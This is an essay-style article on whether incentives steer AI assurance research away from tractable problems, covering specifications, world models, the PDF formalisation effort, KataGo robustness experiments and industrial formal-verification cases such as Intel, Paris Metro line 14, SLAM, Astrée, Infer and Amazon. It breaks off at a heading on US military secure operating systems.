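# Incentives that steer AI assurance research away from tractable problems

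## AI assurance and what makes a system tractable

AI assurance means producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in how an AI system will behave. The idea comes from the engineering of aircraft, railways and other dangerous machinery, where the people responsible for a risk have to show why they believe a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will never, or only very rarely, behave in certain harmful ways. They want "rarely" to be quantified, for example as once in a million demands. They give the usual target for computers that control physical equipment as less than one failure in a billion.

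Testing alone cannot show that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion demands. A system that fails on a fraction p of demands passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure, all drawn from the conditions the system will meet in service. Engineers therefore also rely on detailed knowledge of how the system works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby think this knowledge is currently unattainable for systems that learn from data, because training produces inner workings that nobody designed or can read closely.

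Researchers disagree about where to apply assurance first. Some think methods mature best on narrow systems, which are built for one bounded task in a known setting. In their view, career rewards draw researchers away from these systems and toward general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which takes on open-ended tasks in open-ended settings. Other critics argue instead that AI safety researchers already spend too much time on easy problems.

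### The vocabulary, on a door lock

Suppose the owner of a storeroom wants a keypad lock that never opens without the right code. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For this lock, it could be that the controller sends the signal to withdraw the bolt only when the four digits in its memory match the stored code. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Each of the four places in the lock's memory is either blank or holds one of ten digits, and the bolt is either in or out, so for a given code the controller has at most 11^4 × 2 = 29,282 states. The proof is easy because a computer can check all of them.

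The proof covers only signals, so the owner needs a world model to draw conclusions about the door. A world model is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts. For the lock, it would include the assumptions that the bolt moves only when the signal arrives, that a power cut leaves it in place and that the door frame holds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world model, a proof can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, never to outcomes. The paper also gives a simple estimate of how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 10,000 uses of the door, that lower bound is 99 percent if ε is one in a million, but 37 percent for the same proof if ε is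 one in ten thousand.

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The owner's case might combine the proof about the controller with other evidence, such as bench tests of the bolt, a locksmith's failed attempt to force the door and a rule for changing the code when someone leaves the firm.

Even this small specification is incomplete. A lock that never opens would meet it, and so would a lock that keeps people inside during a fire. Proving that a lock meets the specification would not reveal either problem, because the specification allows both.

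### The claim and its premises

The claim that incentives steer assurance research away from tractable problems rests on several premises, and different evidence bears on each.

- Assurance methods mature through use on systems they can already handle. Users find the faults in the tools, pay for better ones and give specialists somewhere to learn. The rival account is that ambitious targets force the inventions, and the test between the two is what the most ambitious verification projects left behind.
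- Formal verification matured in this way. The history of its adoption, by chip makers and cloud companies among others, can bear this out or contradict it.
- AI is similar enough for the lesson to carry over. This is a matter of transfer, the degree to which a method developed on one kind of system works on another. The relevant evidence is the record of neural network verification, from small aircraft controllers upward, together with the attempts at guarantees for general-purpose AI.
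- Credit, meaning the recognition, posts and funding that scientists receive for results, pulls researchers toward impressive hard cases, and commercial demand does the same. Models and data on how scientists choose problems bear on this. So does the opposite complaint, that safety researchers are streetlighting: working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, not because anyone needs its answer.
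- So effort is misplaced, and more of it should go to narrow systems. This follows only if work on narrow systems pays off in time to be of use on the others.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. If little of what researchers might learn on narrow systems transfers, they could be right to concentrate on the hard cases, even if they do so for poor reasons such as prestige.

### Difficult and merely expensive

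A problem is tractable when existing methods, or modest extensions of them, can solve it at a cost someone would pay. In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Mike Dodds, a scientist at Galois, an American research company that sells formal verification, explains that every client has a break-even line. A project whose benefits fall short of its costs does not happen, however impressive it would be. The best-known verified systems, among them the operating system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert, began as publicly admired research projects with research funding. They showed that such work was possible, but not that a customer would buy it. Dodds recounts a colleague's talk with a maker of high-assurance systems who had no interest in greater correctness, since the company neither won nor lost sales on reliability. The company's difficulty was compliance testing, which it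 had to complete before it could sell the product.

Small changes in the question can also change whether a project is tractable. When Galois verified cryptographic code for Amazon's cloud business, it proved one version of the main theorems for a fixed set of key sizes and another for keys of any size. The two versions look nearly identical, but the second took almost as much additional work as the first.

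Cost is only one of the obstacles. In a companion essay, Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Dodds separates problems that are difficult from problems that are merely expensive. He imagines hostile aliens demanding a formally verified version of GCC, a large and widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). Humanity could hire enough mathematicians to deliver it, because people have already built a smaller verified compiler. He bets it would cost less than the 2.2 to 2.4 billion dollars he gives for one phase of the Marvel films. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, money would not help much, because no one can state exactly what a web browser is supposed to do.

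By the definition above, GCC is not tractable either, since no one will pay to verify it. But the cost of verification has been falling. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) noted that even engineers of medical devices and aircraft seldom use formal methods, which he attributed to the labour of writing proofs, and he expected AI to change that. Within a few months it had begun to. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and had then proved the code correct for every possible input. Work like this can make a problem tractable within a year if cost was the only obstacle. Dodds guesses that once proofs are cheap, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what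 to want.

### What a usable specification looks like

The essay lists five traits that the most useful formal specifications tend to share. They are mathematically clean, meaning they can be written using a fairly simple set of concepts. They are easy to reason about, by intuition or by machine. They are encapsulated, meaning the system has a clear boundary and the specification describes what happens there. Designers and users broadly agree that they are the right specifications. They are also stable, so a modest change to the system does not force a rewrite. Dodds's example is the automatic check built into the programming language Rust, which guarantees that a program will not make certain memory errors. The guarantee covers very little of what a program does, but everyone understands it and it does not have to change when the program is revised.

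Compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and parsers (programs that read structured data) naturally have these features, and they are also the systems where formal verification has succeeded. Dodds takes this overlap as a warning that the successes may not generalise far. Most systems have a core that follows some clear rule and a large surrounding area where even the designers do not know what should happen. When asked "should the specification allow this?", clients often answer that they have never thought about it.

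Dodds (2024), in *Proofs in the Wild*, arranges kinds of system on a ladder of rising difficulty:

1. a cryptographic algorithm
2. an operating system
3. a document format
4. a system that controls physical equipment, such as a nuclear reactor
5. a web browser
6. an AI-driven tool for chemical synthesis
7. a general conversational AI

Higher on the ladder, the systems are more complex and ambiguous, their users disagree more about what they should do, and the outside world affects them more. He says industry really has examples only of the lowest two rungs. He compares a case from each end. For an operating system, an engineer may require that data never flow from a high-security area to a low-security one. The engineer can tag each piece of data with a security level, describe every operation in logic and prove that each one preserves the rule. Some questions remain, such as whether the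 physics of the hardware is in scope, but the work can start. For the chemical tool, the requirement is that it never produce a substance that harms people. To write that down, someone would need a fine-grained probabilistic model of chemistry and human biology, an account of "harm" that reflects law and custom, and a theory of what people might make by combining products that are harmless on their own.

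The ladder is a practitioner's judgement from 2024, and it is slightly at odds with other evidence. Dodds's own list of Galois projects includes formally verified drone controllers, which would belong on the fourth rung, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety specifications as routine in controller design. Both can be right, because the ladder ranks systems by how hard it would be to specify them completely, while an engineer who proves that a drone stays inside a safe region has specified only one property. Most buyers of a proof want much less than a complete specification.

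### The case of PDF

The Portable Document Format (PDF) is on the third rung and looks as though it should be easy. It has an international standard, an industry body that maintains it, about 60 viewing programs and plenty of examples. In 2018 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started the SafeDocs programme to make electronic documents safer, with PDF as its main test. As part of that programme, Galois worked closely with the PDF Association and spent several years trying to turn the standard into a formal specification.

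The PDF standard is 1,000 pages of English and, as DARPA (2023) reported, relies on more than 70 other documents. Galois's *Room for Disagreement* describes one gap that dated from the first version in 1993. A small picture embedded in a page carries a list of labelled values, and each label has a long and a short form, such as Width and W. The standard did not say what a viewer should do when a picture has both forms with different values. A test file of eight pictures, most of them with conflicting labels, looked plainly different across six prominent viewers. Galois's engineers ran into the problem while trying to tidy up their own formal definition. There were several reasonable fixes, including banning such files or using the last value, and the PDF Association ruled that the short form takes precedence.

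That gap could be fixed, but Dodds saw no clear way to solve the larger problem of writing a formal PDF specification that everyone would accept. When a document fails to open, people blame the viewer rather than the program that wrote the file, so makers of viewers have a strong incentive to open as many files as possible. Each viewer repairs faulty files in its own way. In a large collection, some files are clearly good and some clearly malicious, but for most, Dodds writes, there is no clear answer. After years of work and tests on millions of files, the formal specification still differed from what real PDF readers do. It also didn't capture what the people involved thought correct behaviour should be.

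The project did well against a different goal. By DARPA's count, participants submitted 117 clarifying edits to the international standard, and 88 had been approved by June 2023. Galois also built a reference parser for PDF. *Daedalus* (2024) reports that when testers attacked it and several rivals, it was the only one found to have no defects. The engineers could build a parser that withstood these attacks even though nobody could say exactly what a PDF is.

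Results from 2026 are mixed on whether AI can write the missing specifications as well as the proofs. In the benchmark *LiveFMBench* (2026), language models and agents failed to produce correct formal specifications even under favourable conditions. *Specula* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents wrote formal models of five real systems that captured the essential behaviour and reproduced known bugs. For large codebases, however, *Specula* found that the agents' formal models often left out important behaviour and allowed states the real system never reaches, and it proposes a remedy. Such failures will probably become less common as AI improves. Confirming that a specification means what people intend is harder to automate. *AutoAssumption* (2026) explains that Lean checks a proof against the problem statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the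 field means by it. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes the same distinction and doubts that people can ever hand over the job of deciding what to ask. With PDF, a more skilled author, human or machine, would not have solved the problem, because the users had not agreed on what they wanted. *It's the Specification, Stupid!* therefore treats writing large specifications as a mainly social process that needs its own incentives.

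### Hard systems and hard questions

Whether the PDF project failed or succeeded depended on what one asked of it, and the same is true of AI. A system is hard if it is large, opaque or difficult to specify, regardless of what anyone asks about it. Questions about even a small system can be hard, meaning that no known method can answer them.

A short program can be hard to verify. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* mentions a program that crashes if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and it has remained unproven since the eighteenth century. The program would take about a dozen lines, and its specification, "never crashes", has all five of Dodds's marks. But nobody can prove that the program meets this specification without first proving the conjecture. The essay's own point is that real code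 rarely looks like this, and that a colleague reviewing such a program would send it back.

Conversely, a very large system can have properties that take one line to prove. A language model turns its internal scores z into probabilities for the next word fragment by the formula p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Every term is positive and no term exceeds the sum, so each probability lies between 0 and 1, however many weights the model has. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, gives this as the sort of fact one could prove about a model, in contrast to the facts people want. The talk adds that a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as true real numbers are worthless. Even the one-line proof has to account for the limits of computer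 arithmetic, because a large enough score can make a carelessly written program overflow and return no number at all.

Both examples count against Dodds's hypothesis that once a good specification exists, the only obstacle to verification is the resources it takes. The hypothesis is plausible for software that people wrote, because a programmer usually has some reason to think the code works, and a proof can follow that reason. A trained network doesn't come with such a reason.

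A tractable problem can therefore be large, laborious and important. Meta's analysis tool Infer checks millions of lines of code for memory errors, though it raises some false alarms and misses some errors, whereas the Goldbach program is small but intractable. One accurate formal model of the programming language C took several person-years to build, test and discuss, all with known methods. Dodds thinks the cryptographic code that Galois verified for Amazon may be the most heavily used verified code ever.

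There is a risk, though, that researchers will pick a property because they know how to write it down. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that work on verifying learned models has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, above all local robustness. In its simplest form, local robustness requires that a network give the same answer for an input x as for every input x′ within a distance ε of x. This requirement is easy to formalize, but a network can meet it even when its answer for x is wrong.

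Narrowness does not guarantee tractability either, as Go shows. A Go program has one task, and its rules are a complete and exact world model. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) gave other reasons for thinking Go a favourable setting for making a network reliable in the worst case. Go programs already play far better than people, an opponent can attack only through legal moves, and because the game is already a contest, making a program robust need not weaken its ordinary play. They studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and had a known weakness to start from. KataGo loses to a trick that leads it to give up a ring-shaped group of stones, which amateurs can learn to defend against in a short time.

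The researchers tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, adding examples of the trick to its training. This stopped the original attacker completely, but after retraining against the defended network, the attacker won 92 percent of games, using 8 percent of the computing power spent on the defence. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the final defender's computing power, beat it in 81 percent of games at a moderate depth of search. Replacing the network's architecture did not remove the weakness either. Even with a clear goal, Tseng and colleagues had to devise three definitions of robustness, and the first, that the program should make no losing blunder a human would avoid, relies on human judgement. Some guarantees about KataGo are still easy, such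 as ensuring that it never plays an illegal move by checking each move against the rules before it is played.

A collision-avoidance controller, which advises a pilot to turn or climb when another aircraft comes near, is a better candidate. It receives a few numbers, such as distance, bearing and speed, and returns one of a few instructions. Engineers can write requirements over those numbers that pilots and regulators will accept, and researchers have proved properties of small neural networks that do this job. Engineers must also limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre in the world model, because if it could do anything, some collision would always be possible and no controller would pass. The proof holds within those limits. If the distance had to come from a camera, a proof would also need a formal definition of what an aircraft looks like, which no one has.

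A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is at the top of Dodds's ladder, where both the system and the question are hard. As Dalrymple and colleagues observe, whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and the person who follows it, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the system itself "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from an opaque network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, so there is no agreed specification, a problem PDF also had.

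Engineers can still ask easier questions about the same chatbot. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing little trust in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler systems, or guards, some of which conventional methods can assure to a high standard. Suppose a company lets its chatbot order supplies. A short program between the chatbot and the bank can refuse any payment above 100 dollars that lacks a manager's approval, and a proof about that program holds regardless of the model's behavior or size. The method works because a payment amount is a number. A guard against bad medical advice would have to interpret the advice's meaning, which would probably require another language model.

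## How formal verification came into industrial use

Most companies that adopted formal verification began with a problem as limited as the payment guard, either one property that engineers could state exactly or one component small enough to analyse completely. Their experience is the main evidence for the claim that assurance methods mature on systems they can already handle. The field is still small. In 2024 Dodds guessed, with low confidence, that fewer than 1,000 engineers in American industry worked mainly on proofs.

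### Three families of method

Automated program analysis works out facts about a program from its source code, without running it. Suppose a program reads entry number i of an array whose four entries are numbered 0 to 3. The analyser calculates a range for i and raises an alarm if that range extends beyond 0 to 3, as a range of 0 to 10 would. As long as the range includes every value i can take, the analyser misses no errors of this kind, but it may raise false alarms, because the range can also include values that never occur. Some analysers reduce false alarms by ignoring part of what a program can do, so they miss some errors. Engineers with no training in logic can run these tools on millions of lines of code, but each tool looks for only a few kinds of error.

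Model checking explores every state a system can reach and compares each one with the specification, as a computer could do for the keypad lock. If some sequence of steps breaks the specification, the model checker prints that sequence, and engineers can follow it to the fault. But the number of possible states multiplies with each added component, so ten components with ten states each can have up to 10 billion states between them. Some model checkers describe large sets of states by formulas instead of listing them, but ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues warn in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024) that a model of a realistic system may still not fit in a computer's memory. Engineers therefore use model checking on small components, or on a simplified model of something larger.

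In interactive theorem proving, a person writes a proof with the help of software, and a program checks every step. A proof can cover all numbers at once, so this method can handle systems with infinitely many states and establish much deeper properties than the other two. It takes a great deal of expert labour. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* describes a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. Changing the program later means redoing part of the proof, which takes a similar amount of work per line. These figures come from before AI could write proofs, as do nearly all those in the cases below.

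### Intel's arithmetic units

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. Intel could not fix the hardware fault with a software update, and it set aside $475 million to cover the cost, including replacement chips. *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019) reports that Intel's managers told the engineers never to let it happen again, and that by 1996 the company was proving properties of the Pentium's arithmetic unit.

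Arithmetic was a good place to start because engineers already had an exact definition of the right answer and could not test every case. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, 2009). Testing one input per clock cycle, at 2.66 billion cycles a second, would take more than 10^31 years.

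Intel's main technique is symbolic simulation. Instead of feeding a circuit particular zeros and ones, as an ordinary simulator does, a symbolic simulator feeds it variables, such as a and b, and works out the output as a formula. If the output should be 1 only when both inputs are 1, the tool compares the circuit's formula with "a and b", which checks all four cases in one run. With 160 variables, one run can check all 2^160 cases, provided the formulas stay small enough to store. The formulas for multiplication and division grow too large, so engineers split the calculation into stages and prove each stage separately.

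Intel expanded its use of formal verification over several generations of chip. It was a one-off research project on the Pentium Pro. The Pentium 4's own development organisation then took it on, and the Core 2 team extended it to almost all the calculations in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out instructions. On the Core i7, the team dropped most testing of that cluster, which had more than 2,700 distinct low-level instructions, and relied on proof instead. Five to eight people worked on the verification at any time, about as many as on a normal testing team or slightly more, and the work took about 20 person-years in total.

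Three bugs in the cluster got through to manufactured chips, the fewest for any cluster in the design. Simulations of the whole chip caught two others that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues traced three of the five to mistakes in the formal specification and two to proofs that the team had not finished in time. In one case, the design and the specification both reused material from an earlier project, so both missed the same intended change.

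Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, wrote that comprehensive formal verification of execution units had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades. After researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws that let attackers read data they should not see, Bar Kama and Kaivola applied the existing tools to the execution cluster and found previously unknown potential data leaks. The tools transferred from checking correctness to finding security leaks, though both tasks concerned the same circuit.

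### The Paris Metro

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 without drivers, so the operator, RATP, needed strong evidence that the train control software was safe. The software's developers used the B method, in which engineers write an abstract specification and then rewrite it in more and more detail until it becomes a program. At each step, a tool lists the statements they must prove to show that the new version still satisfies the previous one. An early version might require only that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. A later one might keep a table of occupied stretches, and the engineers would have to prove that every change to the table preserves the rule.

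Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, said line 14's safety-critical software had 86,000 lines of Ada code. It required 27,800 proofs. Software found all but 8.1 percent of them automatically, and people did the rest in 7.1 person-months. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* lists 158,000 lines and 43,610 proofs for a later project, the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, where people did 3.3 percent of the proofs in 4.6 person-months. By these figures, people completed about 315 proofs a month on both projects, and the later one took them less time because the tools left them fewer proofs to do.

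Proving was also a small part of the work. On New York's Canarsie subway line, whose on-board safety software alone was larger than all of line 14's, a team spent 28 person-months turning the requirements into formal ones, which meant working out precisely what the software should do. Refining these into code, proving, and functional testing took nine person-months each.

CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the control software still protected the line after more than 25 years, and quotes an RATP official who in 1998 called it almost perfect the first time. CLEARSY sells the main tool for the B method, so it has a commercial interest in this account, but the method did spread. Ter Beek and colleagues count about 100 metro lines that run an Alstom control system analysed with B. Regulation helps to explain the demand, since the European standard for railway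 software highly recommends formal methods where the limit on dangerous failures is between about one in 10 million hours and one in a billion hours.

### Windows device drivers

A device driver is a program that an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware, such as a printer. Hardware makers write many of the drivers for Windows, and a faulty driver can crash the whole computer. Around 2000, researchers at Microsoft began building SLAM, a tool that checks whether a driver follows the rules for calling Windows functions. Under one rule, a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a software lock, a mechanism that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.

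*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* explains how the tool avoids examining all of a driver's data. SLAM first makes a simplified copy of the driver that keeps every branch, loop and function call but only a few true-or-false facts about the data. It then model-checks the copy. If it finds a path on which the copy breaks the rule, it tests whether the original driver could follow that path. If not, SLAM adds whichever fact rules the path out and tries again.

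Suppose a driver acquires a lock if x > 0 and later releases it if x > 0. The first simplified copy of the driver doesn't track x, so the model checker finds a path that releases the lock without acquiring it. No value of x allows that in the real driver. SLAM makes a new copy that tracks whether x > 0, and this copy passes. The process might never end for some programs, but on the two main classes of Windows driver it gave a definite answer at least 97 percent of the time.

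Microsoft turned SLAM into a product called Static Driver Verifier and used it as a quality check while developing Windows 7. Engineers ran it after all their other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed every bug. The defects it reported were real 90 percent of the time in one class of driver and 98 percent in the other. In another run, it checked 100 drivers, totaling 450,000 lines, against 80 rules in about 30 hours on one eight-core machine. Microsoft had also built the tool for other companies that write drivers, but it had no reliable figures for their drivers.

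Writing the rules was hard at first, and a senior manager remarked that it took a PhD. But Microsoft could check thousands of drivers against each rule, so it was worth developing guidelines and teaching other people to write them. Specialists in formal verification wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version. Software engineers and interns without that background wrote or revised the other 150. When a rule was awkward to express for a new set of driver functions, Microsoft's designers also tried to rework the functions to make them easier to verify.

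SLAM could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, code that runs several tasks at once, or properties that depend on complicated data structures in memory. Drivers suited it because the largest in the test had about 30,000 lines and most of the rules concerned the order of function calls.

### Airbus flight-control code

Airbus wanted formal verification because testing was becoming too expensive as its software grew. Astrée, a program analyser developed by French academics, can prove that a program is free of certain run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, who built it with some public research funding, wrote in 2005 that proving this was only part of verifying such software. A program without these errors can still steer an aircraft the wrong way. AbsInt, the company that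 sells Astrée, reports that in 2003 the tool proved the absence of these errors in the main flight-control software of an Airbus model, analysing 132,000 lines in 80 minutes on a PC.

Because Airbus wanted a proof, its engineers had to deal with every alarm, false or not. Delmas and Souyris describe in *Astrée* how they did this for a control program of about 200,000 lines, which took around six hours to analyse each time. The first run gave 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used function, for which Astrée calculated ranges that were far too wide. The engineers couldn't correct this themselves, so the tool's developers added a setting that reduced the number to 327. Most of the remaining alarms came from a function that looked values up in a table. The engineers added instructions to the code that made Astrée analyse each table position separately, and only 11 alarms were left.

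At least one of the 11 alarms pointed to a real fault. The program tested two hardware inputs before dividing by their sum, but the inputs could change between the test and the division. The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero, even though they were not experts in program analysis.

The tool was this precise because its developers had specialised it for one family of programs, which read their inputs, calculate outputs and wait for the next clock tick. When Delmas and Souyris tried it on an avionics program at the edge of that family, the developers again had to improve the tool to remove a false alarm. Extending the approach to avionics programs that run many tasks at once took a separate research project, which produced a successor, AstréeA. ANR, the French national research agency, reported that after four years AstréeA could analyse a 1.6-million-line program from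 Airbus, but still raised many alarms.

### Facebook's Infer

Infer also came out of academic work on small programs. According to a case study for REF, the British government's assessment of university research, Infer's core engine originated in papers from 2005 onwards, and Facebook's engineers optimised the engine but kept it essentially the same. Infer looks for errors such as memory leaks and attempts to use data that isn't there. It analyses each procedure on its own and stores a summary of what the procedure needs from memory and what it leaves there. When a programmer changes one procedure, Infer can reuse the summaries of the procedures that the changed one calls.

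Facebook's static analyzer, Infer, had to handle thousands of code changes a day and report on each in under ten minutes on average, according to *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (2015). *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, by Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, describes the aim as a balance between missed bugs and reports that nobody acts on.

Facebook first ran Infer overnight and gave programmers a list of the bugs it had found, but they fixed almost none. The company then had Infer comment on each change while colleagues were reviewing it, and programmers fixed about 70 percent of the reported problems. The analysis was the same both times, but the first attempt involved only 20 to 30 bugs, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. *Continuous Reasoning* gives two reasons for the difference. Returning to code from last week takes mental effort, and it is often hard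 to tell who should fix an old bug. By 2015, Facebook put the fix rate at around 80 percent.

### Amazon

Amazon began by verifying designs rather than code. Many failures in large systems come from the way components interact, and a model checker can look for these before anyone writes code. From 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, described designs in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's states and the steps between them. Chris Newcombe and other AWS engineers reported in 2015 that they had used it on ten large systems. In the database service DynamoDB, the model checker found a fault that could lose customers' data after a sequence of at least 35 steps. The method does not show that the finished code follows the design.

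Newcombe and his colleagues wrote that engineers could get useful results from TLA+ after two or three weeks. But many found it hard to learn, and by 2025, according to Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai of AWS, teams were also using P, a language closer to how programmers already think about their systems.

AWS also applied proof to small pieces of code that everything else depends on. ter Beek and colleagues describe a proof that the first program to run when a server starts cannot misuse memory, and a library of arithmetic routines, s2n-bignum, used in billions of cryptographic operations a day. The routines are at least as fast as any rival's, and AWS proved that they give correct results on two families of processor. Most of the code in Amazon's other cryptographic library derived from OpenSSL, a widely used public library, and specialists had audited it for years before Galois wrote proofs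 for it.

The most heavily used of these tools may be Zelkova, which analyses the rules that decide who may see a customer's data. It translates the rules into logic and considers every possible request. By late 2022, Zelkova and the services built on it were generating over a billion logical queries a day. A service called IAM Access Analyzer shows customers who could gain access, and they mark each finding as intended or not, so they do not have to write a specification.

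Byron Cook, who founded the AWS group that did this work, said that many of the company's leaders were sceptical in 2016. He credited the group's success to avoiding "shiny-object syndrome" and building tools that quietly change how engineers work. His explanation is close to the claim about incentives in AI assurance, although he was describing his own group's success.

### What the successes left out

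| Case | What the engineers checked | Size of the system | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7 | each instruction gives the specified result | one cluster, over 2,700 instructions | the rest of the processor |
| Paris line 14 | the control software obeys its specification | 86,000 lines | software not critical to safety |
| SLAM | rules for calling Windows functions | drivers of up to about 30,000 lines | whether the driver does its job |
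| Astrée | no errors of certain kinds while running | 132,000 to 200,000 lines | whether the aircraft flies correctly |
| Infer | a few kinds of memory error | millions of lines | any guarantee of finding them all |
| Amazon's s2n-bignum | correct arithmetic | a library of small routines | the services that use it |

In every case the engineers limited the properties they checked, the system they checked, or both. Intel and Amazon proved nearly everything about a small component, while Facebook checked very little about an enormous program. Airbus limited both, checking for only a few kinds of error in one family of programs. Dodds adds that some successes, such as the seL4 kernel, depended instead on huge amounts of labour.

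The cases support the idea that methods improve through use. Intel's engineers developed strategies they could reuse on the next chip, Microsoft learned how people without a PhD could write rules, and Astrée's developers improved it in response to particular alarms on Airbus code. But the original ideas came from academic or corporate research, often publicly funded, rather than from commercial use. The Pentium bug also shows that an expensive failure can create demand that a sales pitch would not. The sample is biased, because companies publish their successes and nobody has counted the attempts they dropped.

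### Why most projects never start

Most of the sales conversations Dodds describes in his essay for Galois end without a project. Clients often ask what a certain amount of time and money would get them, and sometimes the answer is a few definitions. When he proposed four times as much time and eight times as much money, most clients did not call back.

Part of the problem is that the client gets little benefit from a typical theorem-proving project until the last step. Engineers write definitions, prove a series of minor results and finally prove the main theorem. With testing, the first few tests usually find some bugs, and later tests find more.

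Suppose that proof and testing each cost $50,000 a month. A proof takes twelve months and is worth $900,000 when finished, but nothing before then. The first month of testing finds bugs worth $200,000 to the client, and each later month finds half as much as the month before. The third month would only break even, so the client stops after two, having spent $100,000 to find bugs worth $300,000, a net gain of $200,000. The proof would cost $600,000, for a net gain of $300,000.

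The proof looks better on those figures, but its advantage depends on its chance of success and on whether the client tests first. If the client has to pay the full cost whether or not the proof succeeds, the proof beats testing only if its chance of success is above 89 percent. If the client tests first and the proof would have ruled out the same bugs, the proof's remaining value falls by 300,000 dollars to 600,000 dollars, which is exactly what it costs. A proof that would have been profitable on its own is then no longer worth starting.

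Kaivola and colleagues saw at Intel that formal verification looks like a poor investment when a team tests diligently. Testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. The few bugs that remain are in obscure corners of the design, so a little formal verification finds nothing new, and a thorough effort finds only a few more at great expense. Other cheap methods also compete with proof. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* gives the example of Cleanroom, a discipline of careful documentation and code review, which can bring software below one bug per thousand lines without proofs.

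Dodds also found that buyers rarely pay for correctness as such. Many already plan for bugs or design their systems to tolerate them, and would rather spend the money on new features or more staff. This is true even of vehicle and aircraft makers. The companies that did pay usually had a more specific reason, such as the great expense of replacing faulty chips. Ter Beek and colleagues cite an estimate that a later Intel design error cost $700 million.

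Compliance can be a stronger reason than security to adopt formal methods. The manufacturer that cared about compliance testing but not about greater correctness had to write millions of tests by hand, which slowed its releases and made testing jobs hard to fill. It would have bought a tool that shortened that work. Motorola's engineers do use formal models to generate tests for mobile phones, and some teams reported productivity gains of 40 to 50 percent in testing.

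A client may also misunderstand what it has bought. For the Amazon cryptography project, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what the proofs meant. Dodds has seen such caveats disappear as each person explains the result to someone less technical, until the publicity department announces that the system has no bugs. When a bug appears that the proof didn't cover, the client blames the people who wrote the proof.

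Many specialists attribute the slow adoption partly to engineers' lack of training. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a survey of 130 experts in formal methods, in which 71.5 percent named this as a limiting factor and only 2.3 percent thought that formal methods bring no return on investment. These experts have a professional stake in the answer, and ter Beek and colleagues know of only one full cost-benefit analysis of formal methods, for railways. Dodds thinks that engineers mostly judge costs and benefits sensibly. Facebook's experience supports his view, since its programmers started fixing bugs without new training once reports reached them at a convenient time. Microsoft's experience is more mixed, because teaching people to write rules helped make its tool easy to use.

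Adoption also remains uneven. In August 2025, *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* observed that few technology companies besides AWS and the database company MongoDB actively used verification in development, and that researchers usually had to run it for them. This observation doesn't cover railways, aircraft and chips, where the consequences of failure or regulators' demands have supported verification for decades.

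Dodds describes the usual approach as gold plating, in which a company turns to proof only after it has exhausted every cheaper method. This limits the market to a few critical components at very cautious organisations. He thinks replacing the cheaper methods with proof is unrealistic in most situations, but Intel did so for the execution cluster, at roughly the cost of thorough testing. Kaivola and colleagues attribute this largely to code, experience and tried strategies from earlier chips, which let engineers spend their time verifying the design instead of solving research problems in verification.

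## What the ambitious verification projects achieved

The US military tried to prove whole operating systems secure two decades before Intel proved anything about arithmetic. Most of the military's projects went badly, as one would expect if assurance methods mature best on systems they can already handle. But they failed for different reasons, and some later projects that looked just as ambitious succeeded.

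### Secure operating systems for the US military

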